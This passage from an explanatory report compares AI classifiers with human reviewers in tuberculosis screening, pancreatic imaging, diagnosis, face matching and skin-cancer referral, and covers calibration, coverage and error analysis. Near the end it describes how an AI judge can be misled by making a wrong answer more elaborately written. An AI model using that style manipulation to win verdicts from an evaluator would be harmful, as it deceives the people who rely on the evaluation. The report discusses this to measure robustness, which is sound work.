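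Software that gives a score is also hard to compare with people who give a verdict, because its user can choose any sensitivity at the expense of specificity. Lowering the score threshold finds more tuberculosis but also sends more healthy people for tests. For the assessment, the group therefore set each product's threshold so that it found 90% of the confirmed cases, then compared its specificity at that threshold with the accuracy of the human readers in the same studies.

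The evaluations differed too much in method for WHO to combine them, so the group compared ranges. Results for both the software and the readers varied considerably between settings, and the ranges overlapped substantially. The group concluded that "there is little difference between the two". This is a weaker finding than a paired test would give, because the ranges could overlap even if one side were somewhat better in every study.

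In 2021 WHO recommended that the software "may be used in place of human readers" for both screening and triage. WHO called the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

For WHO, the software only had to match human readers, because many clinics have a less skilled reader or none. Members of the group pointed out that general practitioners without radiology training often read the X-rays and may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations. The comparison could therefore understate how much the software would improve on ordinary practice. The same evidence gives a hospital with experienced radiologists much less reason to switch to the software.

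The recommendation has several limits:

- It covers people aged 15 and over.
- It covers digital X-rays taken from the front or back. It does not extend to side or oblique views, and nobody knows how well it applies to film.
- The evidence concerns tuberculosis of the lungs that a laboratory has confirmed, so the recommendation may not hold for disease elsewhere in the body or for cases that doctors diagnose without laboratory confirmation.
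- The software looks only for tuberculosis. A human reader might notice a tumour on the same X-ray, and the group had no data on whether the software could distinguish other lung diseases.
- Other products qualify only if outside testing shows that they perform no worse than the three that the group reviewed.

The evaluators could set the threshold to give 90% sensitivity because they already knew who had tuberculosis, but a new screening programme does not have this information. WHO warns that the same accuracy may require a different threshold in screening than in triage, partly because screening tends to find the disease at an earlier stage. A programme that copies a threshold from elsewhere may therefore get a different sensitivity from the evaluation's. Scott adds that chest X-rays have low specificity in places where HIV and past tuberculosis are common.

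Even at a good threshold, most positive results are false alarms. Suppose the software has 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. If 2% of 1,000 people screened have tuberculosis, it flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 392 of the 980 who are not, so about one in 23 flagged people has the disease. If 15% have it, as might happen in triage, a little over one in four flagged people has the disease.

This is tolerable because a flag leads only to a further test. A programme that follows the recommendation defers to the software on the X-ray, without checking it, but not on the diagnosis. The further test can catch a wrong flag, but a person whom the software wrongly clears may not get that test.

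Software also changes faster than guidelines, and by 2024 the three original products had newer versions and many competitors. WHO therefore invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent testing. FIND, a diagnostics non-profit in Geneva, ran the submissions on its own platform, and a WHO advisory group reviewed the results in January 2025. Six products met the standard, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice from the European patients' organisation EATG. The resulting WHO policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), reports results separately for screening in the community and in health facilities. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and it reminds users that anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

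WHO (2025) also kept the original recommendation in its updated guidelines on tuberculosis and related illnesses. A separate WHO technical specification, *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, sets out what manufacturers' software must achieve if it "can replace an interpreting radiologist". A product that fails to comply loses its place on WHO's list of prequalified devices.

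### Pancreatic cancer or pancreatitis

Tuberculosis screening sorts X-rays into two fairly broad groups. Distinguishing pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, is closer to fine-grained classification. Pancreatitis can produce a mass that looks like a tumour on a scan, and it can cause similar symptoms, such as weight loss. Mistaking one for the other can delay cancer surgery or lead to a major operation on someone who needed only medicine.

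Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, combined 28 studies covering 3,279 patients. The right answer came from tissue or, failing that, from at least a year of follow-up scans and the agreement of a team of specialists. Eight of the studies tested clinicians on the same patients as the AI. Their combined results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

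| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI | 88% (85–91%) | 88% (85–90%) |
| Clinicians | 77% (66–85%) | 80% (71–87%) |

The AI scored 11 points higher than the clinicians on sensitivity and 8 points higher on specificity, but the eight studies had no formal paired tests. Readers cannot calculate McNemar's statistic from the separate totals, which don't show how often the AI was right where the clinicians were wrong, or the reverse. The two intervals for specificity overlap, but a paired analysis of the same patients might still have found a clear difference.

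The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The eight studies supplied 32 sets of results for AI and 14 for clinicians, because several tested more than one classifier or more than one reader. Lu and colleagues treated these sets as independent, although many came from the same patients. Testing many classifiers also gives researchers a chance to report only the best one. Across all 28 studies, taking only the best result from each raised the AI's sensitivity from 89% to 91% and its specificity from 88% to 90%, which is too small a gain to explain its lead over clinicians by itself.

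Many of the studies were small. In one, the classifier correctly identified all 13 patients with pancreatitis, for a specificity of 100%. The true figure could be much lower, since a classifier with a true specificity of 75% would get all 13 right about once in 40 attempts. Half of the 28 studies had about 100 patients or fewer, too few to reliably detect a modest difference between the classifier and clinicians.

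The choice of patients is another problem. Twenty-two of the studies used patients from a single hospital, and 25 used old records. Twenty-four excluded poor-quality images, which a clinician would still have to interpret or retake. About two-thirds of the patients had cancer, so a clinic with a different mix could see different results. Most of the classifiers also relied on a person or a semi-automatic tool to outline the suspicious area first, so they would still have needed people.

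Lu and colleagues conclude that AI "cannot yet be regarded as superior or a replacement". The results do suggest that the AI was better on the patients in these eight studies, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular hospital should let one of these classifiers overrule its radiologists.

### When only some cases get the decisive test

A biopsy is invasive, so doctors usually perform one only when something looks suspicious. Statisticians call this partial verification. It leaves the true diagnosis unknown for everyone who appeared healthy, including any whose disease was missed.

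Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have cancer. A classifier flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy people. If doctors biopsy only those 170, they find 80 cancers and miss the other 20. A researcher who assumes that everyone who wasn't biopsied is healthy will report a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 80%.

In a comparison, the damage depends on whose positives get the biopsy. Suppose a radiologist finds 70 of the 100 cancers. She and the classifier both find 60 of these, the classifier alone finds 20, she alone finds 10, and both miss the remaining 10. The apparent sensitivities are then:

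| Who gets a biopsy | Classifier | Radiologist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 80% | 70% |
| Anyone whom either side flags | 89% | 78% |
| Only those whom the radiologist flags | 86% | 100% |

If doctors biopsy everyone whom the radiologist or the classifier flags, both sensitivities come out too high, because the ten cancers that both missed are left out of the total. The ratio between the sensitivities is still 8 to 7, so the comparison ranks the two correctly. If doctors biopsy only the radiologist's positives, she appears to miss nothing. The 20 cancers that only the classifier found are never confirmed, and a researcher may even count them as the classifier's false alarms.

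Researchers who test a new classifier on old hospital records can easily run into this problem, because doctors chose whom to biopsy based on earlier human readings. Tuberculosis surveys carry a similar risk. To save money, many of them collect sputum only from people who have symptoms or whose X-ray a human reader considered abnormal, so cases that a classifier detects in anyone else don't count toward its score.

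The most direct remedy is to give the decisive test to a random sample of the people whom neither side flagged, and scale up the result. The sample may need to be very large. In the first example, the classifier left 830 people unflagged, 20 of whom had cancer. A 10% sample would contain about two cancers, which scales up correctly to 20. But with only two cases, the plausible range is from about 2 missed cancers to about 70, which puts the classifier's sensitivity anywhere from about 53% to 97%.

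Where sampling is impractical or unethical, researchers can follow people to see who becomes ill, as mammography trials do when they count the cancers that appear between screening rounds. Follow-up can also introduce errors, because a slow-growing cancer may not be detected in time and a new one may develop after the scan.

Confirming some diagnoses with tissue and others with follow-up can also distort the mix of cases. Surgeons don't usually operate when pancreatitis is recognizable on a scan, so patients whose pancreatitis was confirmed by surgery are likely to be those whose scans had already misled a doctor. A study with many of these patients would make clinicians look less accurate than they generally are.

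### Did Microsoft's doctors work under normal conditions?

In October 2026 Microsoft published a comparison in *Science* that found a much larger gap between AI and doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers come in. This is a broader task than fine-grained classification, because the system has to gather the evidence as well as name the disease.

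The main test used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a published diagnosis as the right answer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found that diagnosis in 83% of cases, and generalist physicians with reference materials found it in 36%. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version of the system designed to spend less on diagnostic tests scored 81% on the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

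Part of the gap between the physicians and the AI comes from the conditions under which the physicians worked. In an earlier version of the study, 21 British and American generalists correctly diagnosed 19.9% of the cases and the AI 85%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that these physicians could not use search engines or textbooks, consult colleagues or refer patients to specialists, all of which doctors can normally do. The *Science* version partly answers this objection by reporting physicians' scores both without references (22%) and with textbooks and online sources (36%). Normal access to information raised their score by 14 points, but they still scored 47 points below the AI.

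The physicians still worked alone. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that no specialists worked together. This matters a great deal because the journal chooses these cases for being unusual, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient. Help from specialists and colleagues would have to improve the physicians' results more than three times as much as the reference materials did to close the gap, and nobody has measured whether it would.

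The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists because they are closer to the work generalists do. The AI led by 33 points on these cases, a smaller margin than on the difficult cases but still a very large one.

The simulation could also have favoured the AI. The journal cases were already in print, so the model's training data may have included some of them, or articles discussing them. A simulated patient is also easier to question than a real one, who may be confused or forget a symptom. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. The existing results are good evidence that the system diagnoses written cases better than a generalist working alone, but they do not show how it would compare with the specialists who normally decide the hardest cases.

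Another 2026 study in *Science* found a smaller gap when it gave an OpenAI model the profiles and histories of emergency patients. The model's diagnosis was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but objected to the claim that the model had beaten doctors at emergency decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he points out that the task was to offer a second opinion on possible diagnoses, without managing a patient in real time. That task is close to the relevant one for a reviewer deciding whose diagnosis to accept, though it is less relevant to whether an AI could run an emergency department.

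### Faces and party membership

Outside medicine, the right answer is sometimes known from the start. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues tested people and software on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. Each participant rated how likely a pair was to show the same person, and the researchers already knew who was in each photograph.

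The researchers scored each participant by how often a pair showing the same person got a higher rating than a pair showing different people. A perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.93 for 57 forensic face examiners, who compare faces professionally, and 0.68 for students. The best of four algorithms scored 0.96.

This study gave its human experts better conditions than Microsoft's did, because the examiners had three months and could use their usual tools and methods. They were also the people whose judgement the software would replace in a criminal investigation. But the test was very small, with only 20 pairs, of which 12 showed the same person and eight showed different people. Comparing each same-person pair with each different-person pair gives 96 comparisons, and the algorithm's lead over the median examiner was equivalent to about three of them. Many individual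 examiners also did better than the algorithm. The result shows that face-recognition software had reached the level of professional examiners by 2017, and it has improved considerably since then.

A politician's party is a matter of public record, so identifying it from a post has a right answer, which most text annotation lacks. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers at Annotating Political Social Media Messages* (2025), Petter Törnberg asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and human coders to identify a politician's affiliation from a single post. GPT-4 was more accurate than both experts and crowd workers in all 11 countries he examined, with 93.4% accuracy in the United States.

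With public posts, too, the model may have seen the test cases in training. If it trained on a post with the author's name attached, it could recall the party without interpreting the words, so this kind of test is only safe with posts newer than the model's training data. Political scientists also usually want to know something other than the author's party, such as whether a post is hostile or populist, and no official record can settle that. GPT-4's success at identifying parties suggests that it picks up political hints well, but nobody has measured its accuracy on populism, which researchers would be relying on if they deferred to it there.

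## Calibration and error analysis

A classifier can beat its reviewers on average and still produce verdicts that a reviewer shouldn't accept. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 95% of cases. The first is equally reliable on every kind of case, while the second is right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of the cases and 59% of the time on the rest. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case should always defer to the first classifier, but she would do better than the second on that remaining tenth. She can act on this advantage only if the second classifier's confidence is lower on those cases and someone has tested that confidence against known answers.

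### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it attaches to its own verdict. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as:

P(verdict is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

No finite test can check this for every value of *p*, so researchers sort verdicts into bins of similar confidence. For each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of verdicts in it:

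ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 verdicts:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 |
| 0.97 | 500 | 460 | 92% | 5 |

The weighted gaps are 0.5, 2, 2 and 2.5 points, so the ECE is 7 points, or 0.07. This classifier is overconfident, since its average confidence is 86%, but its accuracy is 79%. A reviewer who accepted the verdicts in the last row would expect 3 errors per hundred verdicts but get 8.

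A low ECE can be misleading, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. Suppose half of the verdicts in the last row had a confidence of 0.95 and were right 98% of the time, while the other half had a confidence of 0.99 and were right 86% of the time. The row would look the same, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be 8 points instead of 5. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning can make this kind of calibration error look smaller but never larger. Using more bins reveals more of the error but leaves fewer verdicts in each. If a classifier's 90% confidence were perfectly calibrated, its measured accuracy in a bin of 20 verdicts would still typically differ from 90% by about five points by chance.

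### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

A reviewer can't tell which verdicts to trust from good calibration alone, as the example of a 4% probability for every skin biopsy showed. Calibration isn't strictly necessary for this either. If a developer halved every score of a well-calibrated classifier, the scores would be badly wrong as probabilities, but the most reliable verdicts would still have the highest scores, and a laboratory could find a suitable threshold by testing on cases with known diagnoses. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues on these grounds that developers who want a model to answer only when it is likely to be right should train it to rank correct answers above wrong ones, and shouldn't rely on calibration for this.

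The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means it carries no information. In the example above, the AUROC is 0.73 if all verdicts in a row have the same confidence.

### Recalibrating on known cases

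A laboratory can correct miscalibrated scores if it has cases with known answers that the classifier did not train on. Guo and colleagues describe several methods, including these:

- Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. In the example, 0.97 becomes 0.92.
- Isotonic regression does the same but also chooses the bin boundaries to fit the data, and never gives a higher score a lower probability.
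- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers.
- Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, *T*. With two categories, it converts the confidence *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by *T* and converts the result back.

With *T* = 1.5, the four confidences in the example become 0.53, 0.68, 0.76 and 0.91, and the ECE falls from 0.07 to about 0.015. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, though simple, worked best on most of their datasets. It doesn't change the verdicts or their ranking by confidence, so the AUROC stays at 0.73. The reviewer now knows how many errors to expect at each level of confidence, but the new scores don't help her tell which verdicts are wrong any better than the old ones did.

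Recalibration makes a fixed threshold safer. *RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of software that labels radiology reports, used isotonic regression to correct a language model's overconfidence. About 20% fewer labels then passed the threshold for automatic acceptance, and the match score of those that passed rose from 0.865 to 0.890.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a method that finds past questions similar to a new one, checks how often the language model answered them correctly, and combines this record with the model's own confidence. In tests, the method consistently gave better estimates than the original confidence scores. A laboratory could likewise check how often its classifier was right on the past cases most similar to a new one.

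All of these methods assume that new cases resemble the ones used for recalibration, and they need correct labels for those cases. A laboratory that recalibrates against its experts' labels will get the probability that an expert would agree with the classifier's verdict, which can be well below the probability that the verdict is right.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of image classifiers that were both accurate and well calibrated, so greater accuracy does not have to bring overconfidence.

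### What a language model's stated confidence is worth

Companies that sell access to language models rarely provide the probabilities behind an answer, so users often ask the model to state its confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

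The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on difficulty, as it does in people. The models were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. In the hardest version of one task, which asked them to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but their chance of being right was 9.6%. This pattern is a problem for fine-grained classification, where reliable warnings matter most on hard cases. But the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and those trained to reason at length were much better calibrated on the age-at-death task, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others.

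Newer models can still be very overconfident. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to check 9,852 texts for problems such as false claims and contradictions. The model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of its decisions. These included 69% of its errors, which a reviewer who checked only the less confident decisions would have missed.

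Some of those mistakes may be wrong labels. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a researcher rechecked the disputed answers in a sample of 240 from another dataset of this kind, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. GPT-6 Astra had 32 apparent errors in the sample, and only 4 remained after the labels were corrected. Wrong labels make a good model look overconfident as well as inaccurate.

How far to trust a stated confidence depends heavily on the task. Liu, Xue and colleagues also tested five "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. Differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and differences between models for 15%. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, found an extreme case with Jev, the first commercial decision model.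 Its ECE was 0.063 when it identified features of Indian English and 0.538 when it judged empathy in conversations between people supporting each other. On empathy, its confident verdicts were right 38.3% of the time, barely above the base rate of 37.1%. The median accuracy across the tasks was 81.5% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9.

Three Claude models were better calibrated than Jev in that study, and Jev was better calibrated than the other 16 language models. The best Claude model had a median ECE of 0.066, compared with Jev's 0.157. The study used human labels as the correct answers for concepts on which trained annotators disagree, so all of these figures partly measure agreement with people.

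ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 questions with checkable answers. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103 and a human volunteer 0.105, but five of the models scored worse than the honest guesser. A small test of chart reading shows how little the raw number can mean. In Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of about 98%, but one was right 97% of the time and the other 84%.

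The test closest to a pathologist's work gave the worst result. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma, a medical AI model, to sort images of bowel tissue into nine types. It gave the same confidence for 96% of the images. The AUROC was 0.499 on the main set and 0.528 on a second set from other patients, so its confidence was little better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Gemma 3, the general-purpose model that MedGemma was developed from, reached 0.70.

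Neither model was accurate enough for clinical use, so the result is little evidence about better classifiers. But it shows how easily a developer could overlook the problem. Sinhal and colleagues chose their prompt for accuracy alone, and a prompt with a different structure produced useful confidence estimates from the same model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that their stated confidence doesn't match it. Better ways of reading that signal may eventually help. For now, a laboratory should treat stated confidence as a raw score and test it on its own task, with the exact prompt it plans to use.

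### The trade-off between error and coverage

A laboratory that defers only to verdicts above a confidence threshold can reduce the errors it accepts by raising the threshold, provided that correct verdicts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A higher threshold also lowers coverage, which is the share of cases that pass it.

Suppose the most confident 70% of verdicts have a 1% error rate and the rest have a 15% error rate. The overall error rate is:

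0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 15% = 5.2%

Of the 52 errors in every thousand cases, 45 fall in the uncertain 30%. A laboratory that looked only at the overall error rate might refuse to defer at all, even though the classifier errs on only 1% of the other 70% of cases. Sending the uncertain cases to people reduces total errors only if people err on fewer than 15% of them.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* measured this trade-off on 4,850 judgements by Jev, most of them about whether an answer was correct or which of two answers was better:

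| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confidence of 1 | 48% | 2.2% |
| Confidence of at least 0.9 | 77% | 5.3% |
| All | 100% | about 11.5% |

Verdicts with a confidence below 0.9 were right only 67.7% of the time, so the threshold separated reliable from unreliable verdicts. But even verdicts with a confidence of 1 were wrong in about one case in 45, according to the dataset's labels.

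Coverage can be very low when the ranking is poor. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had language models grade students' science answers. The larger models correctly graded 78% of short answers in one dataset and 74% of long chemistry answers in another. With a limit of 10% error, they could have graded 31% of the short answers automatically but less than 4% of the chemistry answers. Also, 86% of the confidence scores were above 0.8, so a threshold that sounded cautious would have accepted nearly all the grades.

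The laboratory should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error on another, because the most generous threshold that meets the target on the first set may do so partly by luck. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a stricter method, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, that chooses the threshold so that the true error rate stays below the target with a stated probability, such as 95%. This guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same mix as the test cases, and strict targets require many test cases.

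### How much a clean record proves

A laboratory may check a sample of accepted verdicts and find no errors at all. The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still plausible. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives approximately:

*e* = 3/*n*

Finding no errors in 3,000 cases puts the error rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A single error would raise that upper limit to about 0.16%. With no errors in only 300 cases, the limit is about 1%.

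The rule applies only if the laboratory draws the cases at random from those the policy will cover. Related cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. The 7,180 images in the second set of bowel images came from only 25 slides, and a problem with the staining of one slide would affect every image from it.

The reference standard has to be very accurate too. If it is wrong in one case in a hundred, a perfect classifier will appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 cases. The laboratory would have to re-examine each apparent error before it could establish an error rate near 0.1%. In a field where experts often disagree, perfect agreement with the experts' labels would be suspicious, because it would suggest that the classifier had learned to copy those labels.

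### Analysing the errors

An error rate doesn't show how much damage the errors do. An error analysis starts with a confusion matrix, a table of true categories against verdicts. Here is an invented one for 1,000 skin lesions:

| True category | AI: harmless mole | AI: abnormal mole | AI: melanoma | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless mole | 770 | 25 | 5 | 800 |
| Abnormal mole | 30 | 110 | 10 | 150 |
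| Melanoma | 4 | 6 | 40 | 50 |

The AI classifies 920 of 1,000 lesions (92%) correctly, but its accuracy is 96% on harmless moles, 73% on abnormal moles and 80% on melanomas. In most of its 80 errors, it confuses harmless and abnormal moles.

The next step is to weight the errors by harm. Suppose a reviewer classifies the same lesions and makes 100 errors, and the clinic counts a missed melanoma as 100 times as bad as a false alarm:

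| Error | Harm of each | AI errors | Reviewer errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Melanoma called harmless | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Melanoma called an abnormal mole | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| Abnormal mole called harmless | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Lesion called worse than it is | 1 | 40 | 67 |
| Total errors | | 80 | 100 |
| Total harm | | 710 | 432 |

The reviewer makes more errors than the AI but does less harm. Because the weights can decide which of them does less harm, the clinic should set them before anyone sees the results. It should also take into account that the result depends on a few cases. The AI called three more melanomas harmless than the reviewer did. Those three account for more than the whole difference in harm, and a gap that small could easily be luck.

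Two classifiers can be equally accurate overall but tend to make opposite errors. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested models on finding claims that a source document didn't support. GPT-6 Sol and a decision model called pplx had almost identical accuracy, averaged over texts with and without such claims. But pplx missed 31.5% of the texts with unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. A reviewer could reasonably accept a warning from pplx or an all-clear from GPT-6 Sol, but not an all-clear from pplx or a warning from GPT-6 Sol.

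The laboratory should then repeat the analysis for subgroups, such as each hospital, scanner, age group and skin colour. A classifier that is 97% accurate on nine-tenths of patients and 77% accurate on the rest is still 95% accurate overall. Someone who checks 20 subgroups should expect about one to look significantly different by chance, so surprising results are worth confirming on new cases.

Rare categories need separate treatment because a random sample contains too few of them. If 3,000 brain tumours were spread evenly over the methylation classifier's 184 subclasses, each subclass would have about 16. Finding no errors in 16 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. The laboratory can collect extra cases of a rare category or leave that category out of the policy.

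Confident errors are the most important to examine one by one, since a confidence threshold will let them through. Each may be a wrong label, a poor-quality sample or a real mistake by the classifier. If the real mistakes have something in common, the laboratory can write an exception into the policy.

The laboratory should compare the classifier's errors with its reviewers'. If the AI is wrong on 8% of cases and the reviewer on 10%, both will be wrong on only 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent. If both are wrong on 4%, the reviewer also misjudges half of the cases that the AI gets wrong, so her agreement with the AI is much less reassuring. Liu and colleagues found that their image classifiers, which outperformed people overall, tended to make the same mistakes as each other but different ones from people, even when the classifiers were trained on different people's labels.

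A second AI may be a weaker check than a person with a lower score, because it may make the same errors as the first. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 judgements where Jev's confidence was 1. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different companies. Errors were highly correlated among the more accurate models.

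### Skin cancer referrals in England

A British hospital's experience shows why the kind of error matters. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) follows the first 1,230 lesions that an AI system called DERM assessed at a dermatology department in north-west England. Family doctors had referred the patients for suspected skin cancer. DERM uses photographs, magnified images and the patient's history to decide who needs to see a dermatologist, and it also gives a diagnosis.

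For 711 of the lesions, the patient went straight to a dermatologist without anyone reviewing DERM's assessment first. The dermatologists had 318 of these lesions biopsied. DERM's diagnosis exactly matched the biopsy in 91 of them (28.6%), and the dermatologists' diagnosis matched in 196 (61.6%). The family doctors' original diagnosis had been exactly right in 22.5%. Under a looser standard that required only the right type of lesion, DERM was right in about 52% and the dermatologists in 75.5%.

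DERM was much better at detecting that a cancer was present. Among the 353 biopsied lesions in the wider analysis, the results were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| DERM | 95.3% | 21% |
| Dermatologists | 88.5% | 61% |

Earnshaw and colleagues offer two explanations for DERM's poor accuracy on exact diagnoses. The images in routine use were probably worse than the images used to train it. More importantly, the developers tuned it to be cautious. If DERM puts the chance of melanoma at 5% and the chance of a harmless mole at 95%, it may still report melanoma so that a dermatologist sees the patient. Hospitals can adjust how cautious it is.

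If this explanation is right, "melanoma" in a DERM report means that melanoma is likely enough to need a closer look, and a reviewer who reads it as the most likely diagnosis will often be misled. She could reasonably defer to DERM about whether a patient should be seen but ignore its diagnosis. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest that the system should report only whether a lesion is probably malignant, premalignant or benign. Another solution would be to report a calibrated probability for each diagnosis, so that the system could still err toward referral while showing which diagnosis is most likely.

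The comparison with dermatologists was uneven because they examined the patients in person and could see DERM's diagnosis. The study also has the partial-verification problem. Most harmless lesions that DERM correctly cleared didn't get a biopsy, so its specificity among all referrals was probably higher than 21%, and its sensitivity could be lower than 95.3%.

The researchers found cancers that DERM had labelled as something less serious. Remote reviewers checked 311 lesions that DERM had diagnosed, and four that it had labelled benign were cancers. In the group that went straight to a dermatologist, three lesions labelled as sun-damaged skin were also cancers, including an invasive melanoma. At this hospital, those three patients saw a dermatologist anyway.

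The sample was too narrow to show how well the system works on some patients and lesions. The system did not assess children, large lesions, or lesions on the palms, soles or genitals, among others. Only four of the 1,230 lesions were from patients recorded as African. Even if the system classified all four correctly, its true error rate for such patients could still be above 50%.

### Failures a test set can miss

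A classifier can do well on a test by relying on a cue that has nothing to do with the category. If a hospital scanned most of its cancer slides on one machine, a classifier could learn to recognise the machine, and it would still do well on slides from the same hospital. Sinhal and colleagues describe a related problem in a widely used set of bowel images, where images from the same slides appear in both the training and validation sets. A simple classifier was 99.7% accurate on the validation images, a figure they regard as inflated.

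Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on the right evidence by changing or removing parts of its input. If the verdict stays the same when they blank out the tumour in a medical image, or changes when they alter only the background, the classifier is relying on the wrong thing. Sinhal and colleagues cite an experiment on a medical model that answered questions about images. The model would have looked reliable if researchers had checked only that its answers stayed consistent when they reworded the questions, but it barely used most of the images.

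New equipment and new patients can also lower accuracy. In pathology, variation in stain colour alone can lower it, and correcting the colours only partly helps. A change in how common a disease is can make a classifier poorly calibrated even if it scores people with and without the disease exactly as before. Suppose a certain score occurs in 36% of people with a disease and 1% of people without it. In a clinic where 20% of 10,000 patients have the disease, 720 ill people and 80 healthy people get this score, so it corresponds to a 90% probability of disease. In a screening programme where 2% of 10,000 people have it, 72 ill people and 98 healthy people get the score, so the probability is 42%. A laboratory that moves a classifier to a new setting should therefore recalibrate it, even if its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

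People may also try to mislead the classifier, a risk that a test on ordinary cases can't measure. *JEV-as-a-Judge* examined one possible method, making a wrong answer look more impressive than the right one. Jev chose correctly in 85.4% of pairs when both answers had the same style, and in 76.6% when the wrong one was more elaborately written. GPT-6 Astra fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Misleading style also produced confident mistakes. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, its error rate was 1.5% if the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% if the worse answer was.

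Someone who discovered this weakness could exploit it in every case they submitted, so the rule of three would give no protection. This matters a lot for AI that detects fraud or reviews papers, where people who want a particular verdict supply the evidence, but little for AI that reads biopsies, because tumours don't adapt to the software.

Finally, the classifier can change. A newer version may be more accurate overall but worse on some categories, or its scores may mean something different. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' comparison, one of Google's most recent models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the worst calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.367, and did worse than models from the previous generation. Users of a hosted model may not know when it has changed, and Sinhal and colleagues could not tell exactly which version of MedGemma their provider was running.

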